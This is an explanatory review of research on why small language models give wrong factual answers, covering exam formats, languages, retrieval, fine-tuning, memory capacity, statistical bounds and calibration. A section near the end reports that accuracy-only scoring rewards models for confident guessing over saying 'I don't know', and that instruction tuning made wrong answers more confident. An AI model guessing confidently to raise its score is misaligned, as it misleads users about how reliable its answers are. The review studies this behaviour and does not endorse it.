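Nananukul and Kejriwal measured how much multiple-choice options help models answer exam questions. They gave twelve models 2,576 four-option questions from three exams, then removed the options and asked for the answers in words. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each free answer with the text of the correct option. A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

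Average accuracy across the twelve models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. The table shows the four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest of the twelve on free answers. The third column estimates how many answers each model would have to know if the options helped only through lucky guesses.

| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Free answers |
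|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 50.4% | 30.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 63.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 77.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 86.4% | 65.9% |

The correction assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. With four options, its score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives

k = (4s − 1)/3

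For Llama 3.1 8B, k is (4 × 0.628 − 1)/3, or 50.4 percent. Lucky guesses therefore account for about 12 points of its 33-point fall, and the other 20 or so must come from something else.

One likely explanation is that a model that knows three of the options are wrong can choose the fourth by elimination, even if it could not have named it. Another is that seeing the right term may make it the most probable answer, even if the model would never have written it unprompted. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) makes the same point, that when options are given, the task is often only to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A patient or doctor who asks a chatbot a question has no list of options to give it.

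But some of the fall has nothing to do with medical knowledge, because some exam questions make no sense without their answer options. One in Nananukul and Kejriwal's set reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". For this reason, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) removed converted exam questions that asked for an exception or the least likely option, needed a missing image, or could not be answered from the question alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all their questions, so their free-answer scores are probably somewhat too low.

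The models may also have reasoned less without answer options. MedGemma 4B used about 1,800 tokens per question with the options and about 200 without them, counting both prompt and reply. The other three small models also used far fewer tokens without the options. A longer prompt may explain part of the difference, but a total of 200 tokens leaves little room for reasoning after a long description of a patient.

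*ROUNDS* (2026) supports the general finding with a different set of cases. In its diagnosis tests, seven models averaged 76.9 percent accuracy with answer options and 57.0 percent without them, and accuracy fell for every model on all five datasets. Med42-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, lost 42 percentage points on one set of skin-disease cases.

Multiple-choice scores may still rank models in roughly the right order. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), 23 models answered questions about hospital records supplied in the prompt, and their scores with and without options had a correlation of 0.95. But that test measures reading more than recall, and models with very different abilities are easy to rank. The order changed among the small models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, where MedGemma 4B was 6 points ahead of Ministral 8B with options and 2 points behind without them. Removing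 the options also widened the average gap between each developer's smaller and larger model from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the options had made the smaller models look closer to the larger ones than they were.

### Specialist questions in other languages

Language can matter as much as subject to a model's accuracy. Bi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 95.0 percent on the US medical licensing exam and 52.0 percent on the Chinese exams, while DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 54.6 percent on the US exam and 69.8 percent on the Chinese ones. The exams differ in content, so language alone does not explain the gaps, but a small model's score on an English exam is a poor guide to how it will do on exams in other languages.

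French results for small models look even worse. In *MediQAl* (2025), the best small open model on single-answer medical questions, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, got 23.5 percent right, compared with 73.2 percent for OpenAI's o3. Some of the small model's errors may be cut-off replies, because open models that reasoned before answering often hit the reply length limit.

Most languages have far less training text than French or Chinese. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested six model families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on conversational data. They found very few hallucinated responses in Mandarin and many more in Hindi and Farsi. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so even a widely spoken language can be poorly covered in training data.

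*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* uses two datasets, Mpox-Myanmar, which contains Burmese questions about the viral disease mpox, and SynDARin, which is for Armenian. The study compares Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which helps to separate the effect of size from differences between model families. It also includes SeaLLM for Burmese and HyGPT, a 10-billion-parameter model for Armenian, to test the effect of training on the language itself. Scoring combines semantic similarity, natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, and human checks, which matter because a scoring model may also have seen little Burmese.

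### Supplying the facts or training on them

If small models fail at specialist questions because they lack the facts, supplying the facts should help. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested this with 250 questions on a form of nuclear fusion. A Gemma 4 model scored 34.7 closed-book and 48.5 with documents that a research agent had found. GPT-5.4's score barely changed, from 63.2 to 63.9. The documents closed almost half of the gap between the two models, mainly by reducing Gemma's critical errors and physics errors. The rest of the gap must come from something other than access to facts, such as the ability to use them.

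The alternative is to train the model on the field's texts, so that it can answer without documents. Google did this to produce MedGemma 4B from Gemma 3 4B, which allows a comparison between a general and a medical model of the same size. The table shows some results from *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
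|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 52.4% | 64.1% |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| College biology | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Free answers rated inaccurate | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Medical training raised scores on the two exams by at least 10 points. Google had used part of the data from both exams to develop MedGemma, though it tested the model on questions it had held back. The gain was under 3 points on MedXpertQA, which Google had not used in development, and the score on college biology fell.

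The free answers are closest to what a user would see, but they provide the weakest evidence. Three physicians rated the replies to each of 130 questions. The reported rates correspond to 24 inaccurate replies in 130 for Gemma and 20 in 130 for MedGemma. Even if all 390 ratings of each model were independent, the difference of 3.1 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Sellergren and colleagues describe it as a 17 percent reduction, which is correct but makes a difference of four replies in 130 sound firmer than it is.

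In the MedHallu test, a model has to tell a correct answer from a plausible false one. The reported scores on its hard questions were 0.50 for MedGemma and 0.09 for Gemma. That is a large gain, but like the exams, the test measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer rather than produce one.

When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, the two MedGemma models' scores fell more than any others, and the researchers suggest that medically trained models rely more on the options. But the score they recorded with options for the 4-billion-parameter version on MedQA, 85.5 percent, is 21 points above Google's own figure. They reached MedGemma through an outside service, and a different prompt might explain the discrepancy. The model scored 43.1 percent on the same exam without options, so measured from Google's figure, its fall would be 21 points instead of 42, and smaller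 than that of most other models. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the size of MedGemma's fall is weak evidence that medically trained models rely more on the options.

Older results were also mixed. PMC-LLaMA is a Llama model trained further on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks. In Chen and colleagues' biomedical tests, after both models were trained on the MedQA task, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 39.8 percent and plain Llama 2 of the same size scored 44.6 percent. Both are far behind current models, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

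### Learning the style of a field

Training on legal examples can make a model write more like a lawyer without teaching it what the law says. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,530 examples from Canadian statutes. Each example had a prompt that included the statute and an answer that quoted from it. They then asked the original and trained models 195 new questions, with and without the statute, and searched the real text for every quotation in the answers.

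| Model | Statute supplied? | Quotations | Not found in the statute | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 57 | 21.1% | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Trained | Yes | 344 | 19.5% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Original | No | 184 | 96.7% | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Trained | No | 273 | 83.2% | 0.30 | 0.87 |

When the model answered without the statute, training reduced the share of unsupported quotations from 96.7 to 83.2 percent. But the trained model quoted more often, so the number of unsupported quotations rose from about 178 to 227. It had probably learned that good legal answers contain quotations, and kept writing them when it had no text to quote.

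The similarity scores are misleading here. On both measures, the trained model without the statute scored higher than the original model with it, even though the trained model invented five in six of its quotations and the original invented one in five. The references came from another language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the training had taught the small model to write like it.

Other legal models show little or no benefit from legal training. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal texts, scored 3.8 and 4.1 on Chen and colleagues' two citation tasks, about the same as the general Llama 3.1 70B. In *NitiBench+*, legal training reduced the share of invented citations from 14.9 to 11.1 percent for GLM 5.3 Flash, which still leaves about one in nine invented.

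Porwal and colleagues tested more closely whether their Lamini model had learned anything new. It seemed to do well on ordinary questions: about 82 percent of its answers were correct, and nearly half of those included extra details. Its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. But the test questions closely resembled those in the training data, so the researchers also tested the model on 39 functions and parameters of the Lamini software.

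Of these functions, 23 had names that gave away their purpose, such as "add_data". The model described 20 of them correctly, but could name only 9 when given the description. Of the 16 with less helpful names, it described 3 correctly and could name none. When the researchers listed each of the 9 names it had got right with four similar made-up ones, it picked the correct name only once. Random guessing would have got about two. The model seems to have worked out what a function did from its name and learned little about the library. However, the training set had only 1,260 questions and answers, and a newer model with more data might do better.

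### Training on unfamiliar facts

Training on new facts can also damage what a model already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it did not. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93 percent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it began to learn the new facts. When the researchers repeated the training without the new facts, accuracy stayed stable, which is good evidence that the new facts caused the loss rather than further training in general.

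*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar pattern with facts about individual people. Training a model on new people quickly reduced its accuracy on people it had already learned about, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly solved the problem.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinated more when every fact of one type in the training data was new to them, and concludes that this matters more than the overall proportion of new facts. A company's product manual might fit that description, because the model may never have seen any of its part numbers. Reintroducing a small number of familiar facts late in training substantially reduced the hallucinations.

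Answers written by a larger model can cause a related problem, since they may contain facts that the smaller model lacks. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with trivia questions and the original LLaMA. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version on its own correct answers, replacing its wrong ones with "I don't know". They trained another copy on answers that the 13-billion-parameter version had produced in the same way. These are the average results on 17,524 new questions, after one to five passes through the training data:

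| Source of the training answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 | 9% |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 | 16% |

Training on the larger model's answers more than doubled the number of wrong answers, but the number of right answers rose by the same amount, 787. The two versions are therefore equally good if a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, because the larger model's answers also included fewer cases of "I don't know", which may have taught the small model to attempt more questions.

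Small models don't always need a stronger teacher to learn to hallucinate less. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about a Samsung television using supplied passages from its manual. Training a model on its own outputs reduced hallucination about as much as training it on GPT-4o's.

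## Why the wrong answer comes out: missing facts, failed recall and guessing

A small model can answer wrongly because its parameters don't contain the fact, or because they contain it but the question doesn't elicit it. In either case, whether the model guesses a date or a person instead of replying "I don't know" depends on what its training and scoring reward.

### Space in the parameters

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice between equally likely options. Picking one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, since 16 yes-or-no choices can distinguish 65,536 cases. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used this unit to measure how many facts a model can hold in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained models from scratch on these biographies alone. They used each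 model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits its parameters must contain.

With enough training, models of all sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 1 billion parameters hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of biography and counts about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name, so 250 megabytes would hold about 42 million biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

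These figures assume that the model meets each fact 1,000 times in training. With fewer repetitions or heavily compressed weights, less fits:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 repetitions of each fact | 2 | 250 MB |
| The same, with weights compressed to 8 bits | 2 | 250 MB |
| The same, with weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 88 MB |
| 100 repetitions of each fact | 1 | 125 MB |

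Low-value training text also uses up a model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk with one part of useful text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact occurred 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it occurred 1,000 times. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss in the 100-occurrence case to a factor of 2.

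Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give a later, higher estimate in *How much do language models memorize?*, putting the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for 1 billion parameters. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and calculated how much the trained model's probabilities shortened the encoding of those strings. A model can make a string more probable without being able to produce it when asked, so this method doesn't measure how well a model answers questions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on another family of small transformers and got 0.78 bits per parameter. That was the most its models stored at the dataset sizes it tried, so their true limit may be higher.

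Even by the lowest of these estimates, the smallest Gemma 3 model could store the answers to SimpleQA's few thousand questions many times over, yet it missed nearly all of the questions. The answers compete for space with everything else in the training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens.

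### How often a fact occurs

Models are most likely to store facts that occur often in their training data. PopQA, a Wikidata-based question set covering obscure subjects, provided early evidence of this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises that work as showing that models were unreliable on less popular facts and that supplied documents helped where recall failed. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data. This is far more than the 7 billion parameters that could hold Wikipedia under ideal conditions.

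Li's own test covers facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was about 2 points a month. Newer small models have become much better at reasoning, but apparently not at storing facts.

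The link between size and accuracy is partly built into the test. Li sorted questions by which of six reference models, from small to very large, could answer them, and dropped those that a larger model missed and a smaller one got right. But scores on SimpleQA, whose questions weren't filtered this way, followed model size almost as closely and also showed almost no improvement over time. Only ten models had published SimpleQA scores, so this evidence is modest.

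The results also suggest that each fact about a subject needs its own mentions. Li measured the fame of places and institutions by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them, and calculated what share of the models answered each question correctly:

| Language editions | Questions asking for a name | Questions asking for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6 to 15 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
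| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% |

Every text about a famous bridge names it, but few give its opening year. The bottom row covers only 39 questions, so the fall in the last column may be due to chance. Li also didn't count mentions in any training data. Page views of English Wikipedia articles predicted the results better than the number of language editions did, which fits the explanation, but both are stand-ins for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data.

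### The statistical argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They connect writing true statements to judging whether a statement is true.

Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Set up a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text's distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Let m be the share of test items that this rule misjudges, and let err be the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text. Then

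err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Since each half of the test has equal weight, 2m is the sum of two shares: the share of valid items that the rule rejects, r, and the share of errors that it accepts, s.
2. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/E, so it writes accepted errors with a total probability of at least s.
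3. The model gives all rejected statements together a probability of at least r − δ. Each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones account for no more than V/E. The remainder, at least r − δ − V/E, goes to errors.

Adding the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the inequality.

For example, if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no pattern reveals it, and the acceptance rule can do no better than a coin toss, so m is one half and 2m is 1. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is only about half a percentage point. The model will therefore almost always be wrong about such birthdays unless δ is large.

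A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid errors, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to remove the gap that δ measures. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, and training makes this kind of adjustment.

A result that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to estimate how many facts the training text lacks. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday examples in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20 percent of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthday never appears. The model may well remember the birthdays that appear only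 once, but their share indicates how many others are missing.

With N training examples, a share u of facts seen only once, and at least E wrong answers to each question, the full bound is

err ≥ u − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. For birthdays with u at 20 percent and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 percent with a million training examples, because the third term subtracts nearly 12 points. With 100 million examples, the minimum is 18 percent. The simple rule that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

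The bound's assumptions limit what it implies about real models. It assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another, whereas a name is often a clue to nationality, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores ambiguous questions and doesn't distinguish small errors from serious ones. They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, since a program could look up a fixed set of answers and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound applies to base models, because later training can make δ large.

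The main gap for small models is that the bound for facts seen once doesn't depend on model size. Models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters would have the same minimum error rate if they were trained on the same text. Size matters in a separate part of the argument, where Kalai and colleagues argue that if even the best model of a given design misjudges many statements in the test, every model of that design must write many errors. A small model that can't store most of its training facts fits that description, but they don't calculate the resulting error rate for any actual model.

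### Wrong answers to known questions

Before calling an error a failure of recall, researchers must establish that the model knows the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues asked each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted the answer as known if all six replies matched the reference and as unknown if none did. They excluded the 3 to 5 percent of questions that fell in between.

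They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. The last column shows how often the models got known questions wrong across the types of prompt:

| Model and test | Known | Unknown | Errors on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 29.1% | 3.7–4.2% |
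| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.0% | 30.6% | 4.9–6.2% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 64.6% | 31.8% | 4.9–6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 34.5% | 60.1% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 30.8% | 64.4% | 10.6–13.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 31.1% | 64.2% | 9.2–12.5% |

Llama, for instance, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the change in format, rather than the instructions, may have caused some of the errors.

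These counts suggest that, by this definition, missing facts cause far more errors in models of this size than failed recall does. With the ordinary requests for help, Llama got 5.2 percent of its 15,829 known TriviaQA questions wrong, or about 825. If it again gets all 7,356 of its unknown questions wrong, about one error in ten concerns a fact it knows. On Natural Questions, the share is about one in twenty.

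The definition could misclassify questions in both directions. At a temperature of 0.5, the samples will often repeat the most probable answer, so six matching replies are weaker evidence of knowledge than six independent ones. Six failures also don't prove that the model lacks the fact. Simhi and colleagues tested the split between known and unknown questions by adjusting the model's internal values as it answered, away from those typical of wrong answers and towards those typical of right ones. The adjustment supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only if the model already contains the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent on unknown ones. The difference supports the split, but the corrections on unknown questions suggest that the models did contain some of those facts.

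Different models also fail on different facts. Any two of the three models shared only 9 to 16 percent of the errors that either made on questions whose answers both had learned. A list of questions whose answers one model fails to recall would therefore be of little use for testing another.

### Facts that a model fails to combine

A question can also require a model to use two facts together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In one example from the paper, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Two further questions check separately whether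 the model knows the deciding fact about each person.

The test covers large commercial and open models, with web search turned off. The first three columns of figures are for the setting with little or no reasoning, and the last is for the setting with more:

| Model | Wrong choices | Both facts known | Wrong choices when both known | The same, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
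| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In the low-reasoning setting, about 61 percent of Claude's wrong choices were on questions where it had both facts right. Supplying the two scientists' profiles in the prompt cut its error rate from 23.9 to 0.2 percent, so it could easily compare the candidates when it had the facts. Some of Claude's correct replies may have been lucky, and one correct reply per fact is weaker evidence of knowledge than the six Simhi and colleagues required.

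Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein. They support this with a mathematical model, but it assumes that the prompt barely shifts the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also had no access to the training data. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so simple fame doesn't explain them.

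The error rates don't apply to small models. The paper includes Llama 3.1 8B only in a test of methods for detecting errors. The method of asking for each fact separately still applies, as does the finding that having the facts isn't enough for a correct answer, even in much larger models. A small model would probably have both facts less often, so missing facts would cause a larger share of its errors.

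More reasoning might help a small model use the facts it has, but it can't supply the facts it lacks. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found an average gain of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure.

### Why the model answers anyway

A missing fact leads to a false answer only when the model guesses. In the training text, a date nearly always follows words like "she was born on". A base model with no information about the person spreads its probability over many dates, and the software picks one. The guess has the same form as a date the model has learned.

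Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining earns no credit when answers are scored only on accuracy, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to keep the ones that guess, unless they also use a score that penalizes wrong answers. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

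Kalai and colleagues base this argument on incentives and did not test it by training the same model under two scoring rules. Some indirect evidence comes from HalluLens, where Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer more than ten times as many of the Wikipedia questions as Mistral 7B did. Models so close in size are unlikely to differ that much in what they know, so most of the gap probably comes from how their developers trained them to respond.

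Training to follow instructions can also make wrong answers more confident. When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives a probability of, say, 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Simhi and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B when it gave wrong answers to questions it knew the answer to. About a fifth of these wrong answers had a probability of at least 50 percent in the base model, while about a fifth had at least 90 percent in the instruction-tuned version.

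A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when it has learned the correct one. Across the models and certainty measures that Simhi and colleagues tried, 9 to 43 percent of the errors on such questions came with high certainty. They found similar levels of certainty in a model with 27 billion parameters.

They also tried a prompt that openly encouraged guessing by describing a student who needed only half marks to pass and would get partial credit for trying. With this prompt, Llama's error rate on known Natural Questions items was 13.9 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for the ordinary requests. But encouraging guesses may account for little of the increase, because the prompt also contained deliberate typos, and the prompts imitating a hesitant user led to an error rate of 12.6 percent without encouraging guesses.

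The type of answer may affect how readily a model guesses. In Li's test, models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years and to fewer than 1 percent of questions about capitals. A model can always produce a plausible year, but capitals are also better known, so guessing explains only part of the difference.

### Supplying the missing fact

If small models gave wrong answers only because they lacked facts, putting the facts in the prompt would fix those answers. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each model first answered without any passage. Pandey labelled a question "known" if that answer exactly matched the reference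 answer and "unknown" if it didn't, then asked again with passages from Wikipedia.

In one condition, a search program chose the passages, and many of them lacked the answer. In the other, the first passage always contained the reference answer. Pandey found such a passage for 756 of the questions. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent for the four models that took the whole test. The last four columns cover only those 756 questions.

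| Model | No passage | Unknown, search results | Unknown, answer in passage | Known, search results | Known, answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even with the answer in the passage, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 14.6 percent of its unknown questions correctly. With the passage, it also got wrong 41.6 percent of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. The smallest model had only 11 known questions, so its figures for those mean little.

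Multiplying each change by the share of questions it affects gives the net result. With search results, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 points on the 81.5 percent of questions that were unknown and lost 51.2 points on the 18.5 percent that were known:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

When the passage is guaranteed to contain the answer, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.2 points, and gains of about 4.0 and 4.9 points for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The overall loss therefore depends on poor search results. Pandey's collection held about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, and the better search program's top five results included a passage with the answer for only 28.2 percent of the Natural Questions items and 20.8 percent of the HotpotQA items.

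The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered only 200 questions. It scored 24.0 percent without passages and 16.5 to 17.5 percent with search results. It ran at 16-bit precision, while the other four ran at 4 bits, so compression can't be the only reason that search results lowered scores. Compression may still have lowered the other models' closed-book scores, given how much Allen-Zhu and Li found it could reduce capacity.

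Pandey sorted 2,588 wrong replies to questions whose passage contained the answer. Of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong replies, 61 percent had no meaningful overlap with the passage and 24 percent were refusals. The 3-billion-parameter model called Jutland a body of water when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, it replied that it couldn't tell from the context. In a smaller trial, telling that model to use the passage only if it helped hardly changed its accuracy.

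The definition of "known" probably exaggerates the harm. It requires only one exact match, a much looser standard than six out of six, and it sets accuracy without a passage at 100 percent for known questions and 0 percent for unknown ones. Any change of prompt can then only lower accuracy on known questions and raise it on unknown ones. Asking the questions again in different words, still without passages, would have measured this effect. It probably doesn't explain all of the losses, which are much larger than the 4 to 14 percent that Simhi and colleagues found when they changed the prompt.

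Exact-match scoring also rejects correct answers written as full sentences, and giving a model a passage may encourage it to answer that way. Pandey estimates that accepting these and other near matches would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6 percent to about 21 percent. Some of the passages guaranteed to contain the answer may also mention it without connecting it to the question.

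Misrahi and colleagues got a much better result from a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When they gave it documents, its accuracy rose on nine of 12 sets of questions. It went from 48 to 68 percent on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and from 18 to 47 percent on questions about film plots. It fell from 54 to 50 percent on financial questions, and from 37 to 30 percent on questions about university courses.

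Their search system used a second model to re-rank the results, and a language model graded the replies, so a right answer in a full sentence could count as correct. Either difference could explain much of the contrast with Pandey's results. If a language model regraded Pandey's replies, any loss that remained could not come from the strictness of exact match.

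## Signs of a wrong answer in the model's own behaviour

People who ask a small model a question usually have no reference answer to check the reply against. They can still look for some evidence of an error in the probabilities the model assigns to its words, in its replies to the same question asked again, and in its internal values. But researchers need many questions with known answers to test whether a method based on this evidence works and to set the threshold for a warning.

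### Token probabilities

The cheapest sign is one the model computes anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the sequence probability. Longer answers get lower values, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L)

It is 1 if every token was certain and rises with uncertainty.

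Suppose the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The answer's sequence probability is 0.36 and its perplexity is 1.41. If the model states the same fact using seven more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability drops to 0.17, which suggests less certainty, but the perplexity drops to 1.19, which suggests more.

In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Erbacher, Guigue and colleagues (2024) used a perplexity threshold to decide when a closed-book model should search instead of answering. With a T5 model of 770 million parameters on Natural Questions, the threshold let through 68 percent of the right answers and only 12 percent of the wrong ones. With an 11-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, it let through 53 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones, which is hardly better than discarding answers at random.

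### Stated confidence and calibration

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) prompts the model for a confidence from 0 to 100 percent with each answer. A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and measures the probability of the token for "true".

When Erbacher and colleagues told Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer only if it knew the answer, it replied "I don't know" to 94.65 percent of Natural Questions and got 2.4 percent right. The base version of the same model, given 16 worked examples and the option to search instead of answering, got 28.8 percent right. The instruction therefore probably kept the model from giving many correct answers.

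Stated confidences can be badly calibrated, just as token probabilities can. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 50 percent, of which 12 are right. The gaps are 15 and 20 points, so the expected calibration error is 17 points.

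This model is overconfident, but its stated confidence is still useful because the answers it gave at 90 percent were right far more often than the others. Relabelling 90 percent as 75 and 50 percent as 30 would correct the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues' rule of answering only when the chance of being right exceeds a stated target requires calibrated confidence, but a correct ranking is enough to flag the least reliable answers.

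### Scoring a warning sign

AUROC measures this ranking as the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For example, if five answers have confidences of 90, 70, 60, 30 and 20 percent, and the first and third are right, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

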